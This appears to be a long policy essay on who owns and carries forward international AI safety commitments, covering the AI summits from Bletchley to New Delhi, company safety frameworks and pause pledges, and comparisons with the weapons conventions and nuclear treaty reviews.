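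Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 percent in its results section. The discrepancy seems to come from Palantir, which has a score of zero in the text but 100 percent in the results table. Either way, most companies had published no evidence that they protected their weights.

The companies may hold such evidence privately. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they never promised to publish proof, and publishing some details of how they guard model weights would help thieves. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing evidence. Scores based on public documents can also overstate what a company did, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct undermined them. Meta, for instance,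 earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting sexual exploitation there.

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had an effect, because the researchers had no baseline. They recommend that, six months after signing, companies report what they did for each commitment and make clear what they changed because of it. The White House did not set up such reporting. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded. The commitments were never withdrawn, but they had no office or schedule.

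### Four summits, four texts

Governments' own promises became less specific after Seoul. The table compares the main texts from the first four summits in the series.

| Text | Risks of the most advanced models | Thresholds | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not | None | Joint research and another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Ministers plan to develop proposals before the Paris summit | A network of safety institutes and a scientific report |
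| Paris, February 2025 | No separate treatment; safety is one aim among several | None | Later international meetings |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A general call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | None | Voluntary initiatives |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments agreed to identify shared risks and build "risk-based policies", while accepting that their approaches might differ. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces a ministerial statement that went further. In it, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which a model's risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

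The ministers had stated only a plan and an ambition, but British officials announced this under the headline *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers had a date but had not asked any government or institute to write a draft. The Paris statement contained no thresholds.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements. Governments had not agreed on any thresholds for AI, so each company had to choose its own, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

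The Paris statement attracted more countries than the Seoul texts, including China, which had attended Bletchley but did not join the ministers' statement at Seoul. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A vaguer text might have eased Vance's objection but would have strengthened the British one.

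In New Delhi, companies made new voluntary commitments on different subjects from those made at Seoul. They promised to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI to help inform policy on jobs and skills, and to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. Both promises may be useful, particularly in countries whose languages developers have neglected, but neither would require a company to delay a model, and they do not replace the Seoul promise to stop at a risk threshold.

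### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. METR's *Published company policies* dates that version to September 2023, before governments at the Seoul summit asked the company for such a commitment. Version 3.0, from February 2026, made the pledge conditional, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

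In the new policy, Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace, while the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument, another instance of the prisoner's dilemma, is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original pledge in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, and the new condition is likely to release the company in those cases.

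The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, some of them citing competitors. The panel described a "moving goalpost" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. It wants Anthropic to restore its original pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The panel may therefore apply a stricter standard of adequacy than other experts would. However, the policy changes are public, so the evidence for them does not depend on the panel's grades.

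It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments. The fourth duty contains no exception for a company whose rivals press ahead, but the commitments allow companies to revise their approaches if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons. The policy has changed often since then. METR lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April 2026 and 3.3 in May, followed by 3.4, so outsiders have to check which version is in force to know what Anthropic has promised.

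The institute still ranked the company first of the nine developers, partly for a detailed framework that includes commitments to third-party audits. The public can learn from an audit that safeguards are inadequate, but the audit does not oblige anyone to stop.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All of them made this conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. The institute noted that the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. If the companies mean what they say, they are in something closer to an assurance game, in which each is willing to stop if it is confident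 the others will too, and settling those terms could achieve more than another unilateral pledge.

### What the promises can take credit for

The summits produced some lasting work. After Bletchley, a minister told the UK Parliament that the government had commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim edition was ready for Seoul, and the final one appeared in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The governments had named a person to lead the work and agreed on when they wanted it. They would probably not have commissioned a joint report of this kind without the summit, so it is one of the more plausible examples of a summit having a real effect.

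It is harder to show that the agreements led to the safety institutes. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute on its own initiative around the time of the Bletchley summit, which it hosted, and the summit's declaration contains only a general aim to develop public-sector capability. At Seoul, leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create institutes, which suggests that several governments had already begun. The network linking the institutes is easier to trace to an agreement, because the Seoul leaders stated a shared ambition to develop it and the United States convened its first meeting six months later. Wang and colleagues report that the participants worked on synthetic content, model testing and risk assessment, and agreed on six principles for assessing risks.

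An institute also needs access to models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to testing at Bletchley had not yet given the British institute the promised pre-release access. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed separate memoranda that let the US institute test their models directly. Each agreement had named parties and gave a specific office permission to do a specific job.

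Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the UK government acknowledged at the time that some companies had "done so already". The commitments can therefore have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks on METR's December list. Several of the nine, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, came out in the days before the Paris summit, so the deadline probably affected at least their timing. Some of these companies might have published anyway, because the EU's AI Act was about to place duties on developers of large models.

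Legislators then turned parts of these promises into law. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which hardly existed before 2023. The companies had given legislators a tested format and made it harder to argue that writing one was impossible. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force, so in this respect they worked as intended. But the laws may have improved the frameworks more than the promises did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

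The laws also contain duties that have little basis in the earlier texts. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act requires it within 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The White House commitments included information sharing but set no deadlines for it, and OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

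### Which of the five questions went unanswered

Most of these promises left several of the five questions unanswered. The table gives the omission that seems to have mattered most for each promise, though this is partly a matter of judgement.

| Promise | Missing answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | What act counts as compliance, and who checks it | Average score of 53.3 percent from public evidence |
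| Testing before release, Bletchley | By what date developers must give access | Three of four had not done so by April 2024 |
| Proposals on thresholds, Seoul | Who owns the work | No thresholds in the Paris statement |
| Company frameworks, Seoul | What follows a failure | 12 of 20 signatories had published by December 2025 |
| Company pledges to pause | How a pledge can change, and with whose consent | Four developers weakened theirs on their own |

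The Seoul frameworks and the threshold proposals came from the same summit and had the same deadline. Each company knew it had to publish its own framework, and most of the original sixteen did. No particular government was responsible for drafting the thresholds, and the Paris summit ended without them. Thresholds were also harder to produce because governments had to agree on them jointly, so the lack of an owner probably does not explain the whole difference.

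Ownership can be unclear inside a company, too. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives, and it criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group. Both companies have published frameworks, but an engineer who believes a model has crossed a threshold might still not know who makes the final decision.

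Companies that missed the Seoul deadline have faced little beyond criticism. Mistral had still not published a framework in June 2026, sixteen months late. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. It also said that open, independently examined models are a check on companies that decide in private what is safe. Mistral had promised to publish a framework, though its objections may be a good reason to write a different kind. In November 2026 it was among the first ten companies to sign the Paris Call.

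## Who carries an agreement forward after the signing

Ministers at the Seoul summit planned to propose thresholds for severe AI risk but gave no government the job of writing a draft. Most of them would probably have welcomed one. However, a draft takes months of staff time, and every government could use it no matter who wrote it, so each ministry had a reason to wait for another to start.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose a draft is worth 2 to each government and writing it reduces its author's payoff by 1. A government that volunteers gets 2 − 1 = 1 for certain, while one that waits gets 2 if anyone else volunteers and 0 if nobody does. Suppose also that the governments cannot agree on who should do the work, and that each stays idle with the same probability, q. In equilibrium, waiting must have the same expected payoff as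 volunteering, so the chance that all the others stay idle must be one half. With n governments, q^(n−1) = 1/2.

With two governments, each stays idle half the time, so there is a 25 percent chance that nobody writes the draft. With 28 participants, as at Seoul, more governments would benefit from the draft, but each stays idle about 97 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody writes it rises to 49 percent.

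The model's exact figures mean little, because real governments talk to each other and some want an agreement much more than others do. The model does show why naming one author helps. But a named office with twenty other tasks can still neglect this one, so someone who controls the office's budget or its director's career has to ask for the draft and object if it is missing.

### Five roles that people call ownership

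Diplomats use "ownership" for at least five different roles.

| Role | Can | Cannot | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Choose the date, guests and agenda; use its leader's prestige to win signatures | Bind the next host | France, for the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| Chair | Call meetings and propose compromises | Do much between meetings without staff | The two ambassadors who led the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
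| Secretariat | Keep records, prepare drafts, chase late reports | Go beyond the mandate its members gave it | The office of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| National contact point | Get ministries and companies at home to act | Make another country act | The national authority that each member of that convention must have |
| Funder | Decide which work gets staff | Supply the consent of the countries concerned | Donors to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security fund |

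The host government is usually the most visible participant in an agreement and the first to leave. Its officials work hard until the signing, and then their government moves them to other jobs. A secretariat stays, but it has to ask a ministry for nearly everything, and if the ministry has no contact point, the request may sit in a general inbox. Carrying an agreement forward therefore usually requires several of these bodies to work together.

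### Two weapons conventions

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons have similar aims, but their offices are very different. The budget figure for the biological convention comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), where he notes that an average McDonald's restaurant has a larger budget. The figures for the chemical convention are approximate and cover recent years.

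| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| Office | Implementation Support Unit, Geneva | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), The Hague |
| Staff | 4 posts | About 500 |
| Annual budget | $1.4 million | Around €80 million |
| Inspections | None | Declared stockpiles, former weapons plants and commercial chemical plants |
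| Inquiries into alleged use | None of its own; the UN Secretary-General can send experts | Its own investigators |

The Biological Weapons Convention had no permanent staff for more than thirty years. In that time the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that hold the treaty's official copies, ran a huge secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. Members then spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have created an inspectorate, but the United States rejected the text in 2001. In 2006 members instead set up a support unit with three posts. It organises meetings, reminds governments to submit their annual reports on laboratories and vaccine plants, and circulates those reports, but it has no power to check whether they are true.

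The OPCW can send its own inspectors, who verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Having a permanent staff also let members respond to something the treaty's drafters had not planned for. In 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and its investigators later attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention would have had to recruit investigators first.

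Syria was already a member of the chemical convention when it carried out those attacks, so a well-staffed owner can detect a breach without being able to prevent it. Such an owner also depends on its members' goodwill. In 2002 the United States led a campaign that removed the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, in the middle of his term. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no government has done so in almost thirty years.

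A staff of 500 might not have done the same for biological weapons, which are harder to inspect. A laboratory can regrow a pathogen from one vial, so inspectors have less to count than they do with chemical arsenals, which fill bunkers. The chemical industry had also helped to design inspections it could accept. Governments gave the OPCW more staff partly because its job was easier. AI seems to fall between the two cases. The data centres that train the largest models are hard to hide, but anyone with access to a finished model can copy it as a file.

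### The Nuclear Security Summits

Between 2010 and 2016, around fifty governments worked together to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. They had hardly any international staff, and for a while the arrangement worked well. US President Barack Obama invited leaders to Washington in April 2010 to agree on measures, and they met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

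National officials owned the commitments. Each leader had a *sherpa*, a senior official who negotiated before the summit and then had to get the results through the ministries at home. Countries brought individual pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts", and groups of countries brought joint ones, called "gift baskets". In 2010 Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which terrorists could use in a bomb. The last of it left the country in March 2012, shortly before the leaders met in Seoul. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016.

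A sherpa's position explains much of this, because it allows a sherpa to put more pressure on a ministry than most secretariats can. If Ukraine had missed its deadline, its president would have had to explain the failure to fifty other leaders in person, and he would have known which official to blame.

Obama intended the summits to be temporary, and at the last one the participants tried to hand over the work by adopting action plans for five existing bodies, including the UN, Interpol and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA became the main forum and holds a conference for ministers every few years. It also writes guidance, trains staff and sends experts to review a country's security when the government invites them. About 40 countries formed the Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which senior officials meet every year, usually alongside the IAEA's general conference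 in Vienna.

When the leaders' meetings ended, so did the biennial round of new pledges and national progress reports. The IAEA could not easily reproduce these. It answers to all its members, including many that had never attended a summit, and it depends on voluntary contributions for much of its nuclear security work, so donors influence which projects go ahead. The contact group kept the officials in touch, but they no longer had a date by which their own leaders would need results. The United States and Russia co-chaired another of the five bodies, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which suspended its meetings after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

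In *Losing Focus in a Disordered World* (2020), the Nuclear Threat Initiative reported that improvements in the security of nuclear materials had slowed considerably, and its 2023 index found that conditions had begun to get worse. The end of the summits may have contributed, but governments had probably removed the easiest material first, and relations between Russia and the West had collapsed. The organisation had also long supported the summits, which may have affected its assessment. The record does show that a handover preserves tasks the receiving body already knows how to do, such as training and guidance, more readily than it preserves pressure from heads of government.

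### Rotating hosts and the AI summits

The AI summits have a similar design, with leaders, sherpas and a different host each time, but they have no counterpart to the IAEA that could take over if governments lose interest. In January 2025, just before the Paris summit, the Oxford memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) outlined what a more permanent arrangement could look like. Its thirty contributors included Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's preparations for Bletchley, and two Google DeepMind employees, so some of them had inside knowledge of the series and reasons to want it to continue.

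They describe three kinds of secretariat. Under *light coordination*, the host does most of the work, perhaps with help from a "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, as in the G20. This is cheap and adapts quickly, but records go missing, and coordination gets harder as more countries take part. A *hybrid* keeps a small core team in place over several summits. Each host adds its own staff and can still influence the agenda and the guest list, but someone has to keep paying the core team between summits.

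A *formal secretariat* is permanent and independent of the host, with its own money and the authority to track promises between summits. It offers the most continuity but takes long negotiations to create. Its institutional home also affects who trusts it. Velasco and colleagues give the example of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China.

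The memo recommends the hybrid. The troika would plan together, and countries would choose each host two years ahead. A committee of the leading AI countries would set the agenda for talks on the most advanced systems, and the host would set the agenda for a second, broader track on AI in the public interest. The core team could start small and grow if governments found it useful.

The contributors also warn that formal structure could destroy what made the first summits work. Hosts were free to fit each event to their national priorities, so their leaders invested time and prestige in it, and other governments sent senior people. A permanent office with fixed rules would take away some of that freedom. Velasco and colleagues consider sustained political will more important than any particular design, and they call securing it the main challenge for the series. They admit that the strong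 engagement may have come from the personal efforts of the British and French leaders rather than from the hosts' freedom.

The warning is reasonable, but two summits are little evidence for it, and British officials helped to run both. Companies at Seoul built on the discussions at Bletchley, perhaps because many of the same people were present, and a core team would provide that continuity. Paris was the first summit without the British as hosts. The French government used its freedom to broaden the agenda, and the work on thresholds disappeared. Giving hosts this freedom can therefore attract a leader's attention to one summit, but it can also let the next host drop the promises made there.

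Velasco and colleagues also proposed a timetable. Within six months, governments were to name the hosts of the next three summits and begin to set up a secretariat. Eighteen months later, in a July 2026 follow-up also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that governments had announced hosts through 2028 but still relied on an ad hoc secretariat and on agendas set by the host. They think this limits the summits' long-term effect on policy, and they again argue for a more durable secretariat, joint agenda planning and technical meetings between summits. These changes would require governments to spend money and give up some control, whereas hosting a summit brings a country prestige.

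An office to track summit commitments need not be expensive at first. One the size of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit could keep a single list of everything governments and companies promised at each summit, ask every signatory for a progress update twice a year, and give the list to the next host. It could not force anyone to act, but a host that wanted to drop the work on thresholds would at least have had to remove it from the list.

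### The International Network and the Global Partnership on AI

The International Network solves the staffing problem differently. Its members are national institutes and equivalent offices, which already employ people to test AI models at their own governments' expense. When the Network agrees on a joint test, the participating institutes can assign engineers to it.

The United States hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, two months before Joe Biden left office. The new administration removed "safety" from the US institute's title, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but stayed in the Network. In December 2025 the members also renamed the Network, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute became its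 coordinator.

The Network outlasted the Biden administration, which was its first serious test of durability. Changing its name may have been one of the concessions this required. "Measurement" and "evaluation" describe work that an administration sceptical of AI safety can support, and most of the engineers' daily tasks probably stayed much the same. The new name could still affect which tests the members choose to run, particularly tests for dangers that no government has yet seen in practice.

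The coordinator can propose a work plan and arrange meetings, but it has no authority over the other institutes. If the Japanese institute, say, missed its part of a joint test, the British one could only ask again. The coordinator's staff also answer to ministers in London, who might prefer them to work on British priorities. The arrangement suits technical work that every member wants to do anyway. It would work much less well for hosting the Paris Call's repository, because the host has to press developers for results they would rather not publish.

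China's absence also limits the Network. Velasco and colleagues caution that if the summits relied too heavily on the Network, countries outside it might feel excluded and participate less. They suggest that the Network cooperate with non-members, for instance by sharing information.

Unlike the summits, the Global Partnership on AI began with a formal structure. Canada and France led its creation, and fifteen founding members launched it in 2020 to turn shared principles into practical projects. The OECD provided its secretariat from the beginning, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported its expert groups. In July 2024 the members agreed to merge the partnership with the OECD's work on AI and keep the partnership's name. Six of the combined body's 44 member countries, including India and Brazil, did not belong to the OECD.

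Merging into a larger organisation gave the partnership's projects a permanent employer with economists, statisticians and a regular budget, so they depended less on the enthusiasm of two founding governments. The merger also risked turning an independent initiative into one item in the organisation's programme of work. Earlier, outside experts had sat with governments on the partnership's steering committee. Velasco and colleagues think such a committee achieves little if the outsiders have no real influence over decisions. Even if a merger protects the staff, it may not protect that influence.

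### Who inherits the Bridgetown call?

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Bridgetown co-hosted by the UN and Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on UN member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for each country to put these into practice. He asked governments to develop it within a year and back it with credible independent oversight, according to the AFP report in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

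The call has a date, unlike many AI declarations. But it is addressed to all 193 member states, so any of them can wait for another to produce a draft, and Guterres, who made the call, leaves office on 31 December. According to Mediafax, he said he would recommend that his successor make the control of AI a priority. A new Secretary-General may ignore that advice and can also choose a new senior team.

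In early December the UN still had no successor to Secretary-General Guterres. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reported that the Security Council had held ten straw polls. In the tenth, 11 of the 15 members supported Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, but the four against her included two of the five members with a veto. If the Council doesn't decide by the end of the month, the decision will fall to a Council with five new elected members, who start on 1 January, according to UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres* (2026).

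The UN Charter has no procedure for when a Secretary-General's term ends without a successor. Fakti's *The UN Still Has No Successor to Guterres* (2026) describes two options under discussion, a temporary extension for Guterres or an acting Secretary-General. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official cited in the article, expects that the Security Council and General Assembly could keep working without a leader, but with limits on key appointments and on adopting the budget. A new framework for AI would probably need both key appointments and a budget. An acting Secretary-General is not always weak, though. The General Assembly appointed U Thant to that role in 1961, after Dag Hammarskjöld's death, and he went on to a full term.

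Below the secretary-general, the most obvious candidate to take over the proposal is the office of the UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, who helped to organise the summit. Its staff know the proposal, and they will not all leave when Guterres does. Gill told Goldberg in an interview for *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI* that Bridgetown was a starting point. He named three occasions in 2027 when governments could turn common ideas into action: the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May, the Swiss AI summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. Each has its own host and agenda, and the last falls after the year that Guterres allowed.

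The Global Dialogue seems like the natural place for this work because every UN member can take part, but its mandate is limited to discussion. The first one, in Geneva in July 2026, attracted more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries and over 1,500 written submissions, Donmez (2026) reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the General Assembly set it up to discuss cooperation, share good practice and hold open and inclusive discussions. Governments would probably need to pass another resolution if they wanted it to negotiate a framework.

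Nobody has taken on the role of funder either. Guterres has proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Berliner Zeitung found no donors named in the summit's closing statement and no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that the organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome, so the absence of signatures was partly deliberate. The closing statement is the two hosts' own, and other governments can welcome it without committing to anything.

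A few national governments may be better placed than the UN to carry the work forward. Norway and Finland issued a call for control of the most advanced AI during the General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches in September, and by late November 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, Head Topics reported. Ministers in Oslo and Helsinki have signed the call and could assign staff to draft a framework without asking the Security Council. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, had argued in July that groups of countries could move ahead before all 193 agreed. A framework written this way would start with fewer members, and countries that had no part in drafting it might resent it. The risk of such resentment was one reason for holding the summit in Barbados.

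Gill's office and the two Nordic governments could also divide the work, with the office keeping the text and records and the governments supplying drafters and diplomatic effort. The first firm sign that the framework has an owner would be a decision naming who will write it and when the draft is due.

### The White House accord and its overseer

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is a domestic pledge, but other governments have an interest in whether it works because most of the companies that build the most advanced models signed it. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Brussels Times described it as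 focused mainly on self-regulation.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Unlike the Paris Call, the accord therefore has a named person close to the head of government whom journalists and members of Congress can ask about progress.

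The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it cannot give him the power to enter a laboratory, demand documents, fine a company or stop a release. In his other job, as Director of National Intelligence, he coordinates the country's intelligence agencies and influences their budgets, but he has no general authority to regulate private companies. He may be able to give the companies useful intelligence about foreign attempts to steal their models, and his agencies employ people who understand the threat.

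Clayton's real influence probably comes from Trump. A company that wants government contracts or help with export licences has reason to respond to Clayton. That influence lasts only while Trump cares about the subject, and it can work against strict oversight, since Trump has said he will not "stifle" AI. An overseer whom the President can dismiss is unlikely to press a company to delay a product the President wants released.

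Oversight therefore depends heavily on the auditors and the board committees. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the auditor reports only to the board, the overseer will learn only what the company decides to tell him. Oversight would be stronger if auditors had to send the same report to his office, and if a small permanent staff there compared the six companies' reports. The staff could then pass the files to a new overseer in January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

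## How often an agreement is reviewed, and by whom

Clayton's staff could compare the six companies' audit reports only if the reports covered the same questions and arrived at about the same time. Other owners also need a *review cycle*, a fixed schedule on which somebody examines members' performance or the agreement itself. Diplomats use the word "review" for at least five procedures, which differ in what they can reveal and change.

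### Five procedures called review

| Procedure | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | A member describes its own conduct | Policies, and the gaps a member is willing to admit | The member's own habits |
| Peer review | Other members examine one member under an agreed method | Failures that the member would leave out of its own report | That member's policy, through advice or embarrassment |
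| Scientific assessment | Experts examine the problem itself | Whether the danger is growing | What governments believe, but none of their duties |
| Conference on the agreement | All members discuss the text and their record | Which duties members still accept | The text, or its agreed meaning |
| Renewal of a mandate | Members decide whether a body continues | Whether governments will still vote and pay for it | The body's tasks, budget and existence |

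The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, has officials from other countries examine how a country deals with money laundering. A country reporting on itself could truthfully say that it has a law against money laundering, but these officials can also ask how many people its courts have convicted.

Even a good peer review can miss that a problem is getting worse, because members may have kept all their promises but promised too little. Scientists would notice this, which is partly why the ozone treaty has standing assessment panels. AI agreements so far rely mostly on self-reporting and scientific assessment, probably because neither requires one government to judge another.

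### The case for an end date

A *sunset clause* ends a mandate on a set date unless the members renew it. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that an end date often makes a commitment believable when the future is hard to predict.

For example, suppose a government expects to gain 2 a year from a ten-year agreement for the first three years. After that, there is a one-in-four chance that new technology turns the gain into a loss of 10 a year. The first three years are worth 6. Each of the other seven is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 10 = −1 on average, so the whole agreement is worth 6 − 7 = −1 and the government refuses it. If the agreement instead expires after three years, the government gets its 6 and can renew if the loss has not appeared. The option to renew is worth another 7 × 0.75 × 2 = 10.5 on average, minus the burden of negotiating again.

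Koremenos's example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries whose production was growing fast wanted room to expand. She thinks they could never have agreed on permanent quotas, but that each side could accept one arrangement for a few years and then bargain again. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent under the 1983 agreement.

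She has also tested the idea on a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. About 60 percent dealt with highly uncertain matters, and states were more likely to set an end date for those agreements. One team of coders judged the uncertainty and another recorded the provisions, so that knowing an agreement's end date could not influence the judgment of its uncertainty. The test shows what states choose under uncertainty, but not whether the choice works.

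A permanent agreement does not necessarily require more of its members than a temporary one. Koremenos suggests that the temporary coffee agreements required members to change their existing practices more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did.

The disadvantage of fixed terms is that members can leave at every renewal. Suppose members have a 10 percent chance of failing to agree each time. With three-year terms, a body needs nine renewals to last thirty years, so its chance of lasting that long is 0.9^9, or 39 percent. With ten-year terms it needs only two, and the chance is 81 percent. The real difference may be smaller, because members who have endured a bad agreement for ten years have more reason to leave. Governments can also drop the end date once a body has proved useful, as those behind the money-laundering task force did in 2019 after several renewals.

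Koremenos's earlier model, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, adds the condition that members must be able to learn from experience how the agreement is working. If unrelated events obscure its effects, members will know little more at renewal than they did at signing. AI agreements may have this problem, since so much else affects what developers do.

### Three nuclear conferences without a text

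The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, with a conference every five years to review it. In 1995 the members made it permanent. Countries without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain a target date of 1996 for a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force. Since 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons have still had a review conference every five years, but no renewal to bargain over.

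An NPT review conference needs unanimity to adopt a final document, and the last one to adopt one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). That document called for a conference on the Middle East in 2012, which never took place. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a new plan for one, and the review failed. Russia blocked the 2022 text over its references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied.

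The 2026 conference ended without agreement on 22 May, after four weeks in which the United States and Iran argued over Iran's nuclear programme. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not say who had blocked it (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). Negotiators had already weakened the draft by removing a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all concern about North Korea's weapons, and a direct call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty on their arsenals that had expired in February (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

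Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock in all three years and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Following this advice might produce more final documents, but Iran's programme was among the most urgent questions about the treaty in 2026, and a review that avoided it would have been odd. The unanimity rule makes such issues harder to resolve, because a country accused of breaking the treaty can veto the finding.

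The treaty remains in force after all three failures. International inspections rest on separate agreements between each country and the IAEA, so they do not lapse when a conference fails. Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, but the failed conference did not cause that. The Russian foreign ministry did not regard the missing document as a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026), but analysts quoted in the other reports thought the treaty had lost legitimacy. The members have gone sixteen years without agreeing on how to update the treaty's duties.

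### The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and submits a new one every five years. Two years before the new targets are due, governments review their collective progress in a *global stocktake*. They do not assess individual countries, so no government has to defend its own record there.

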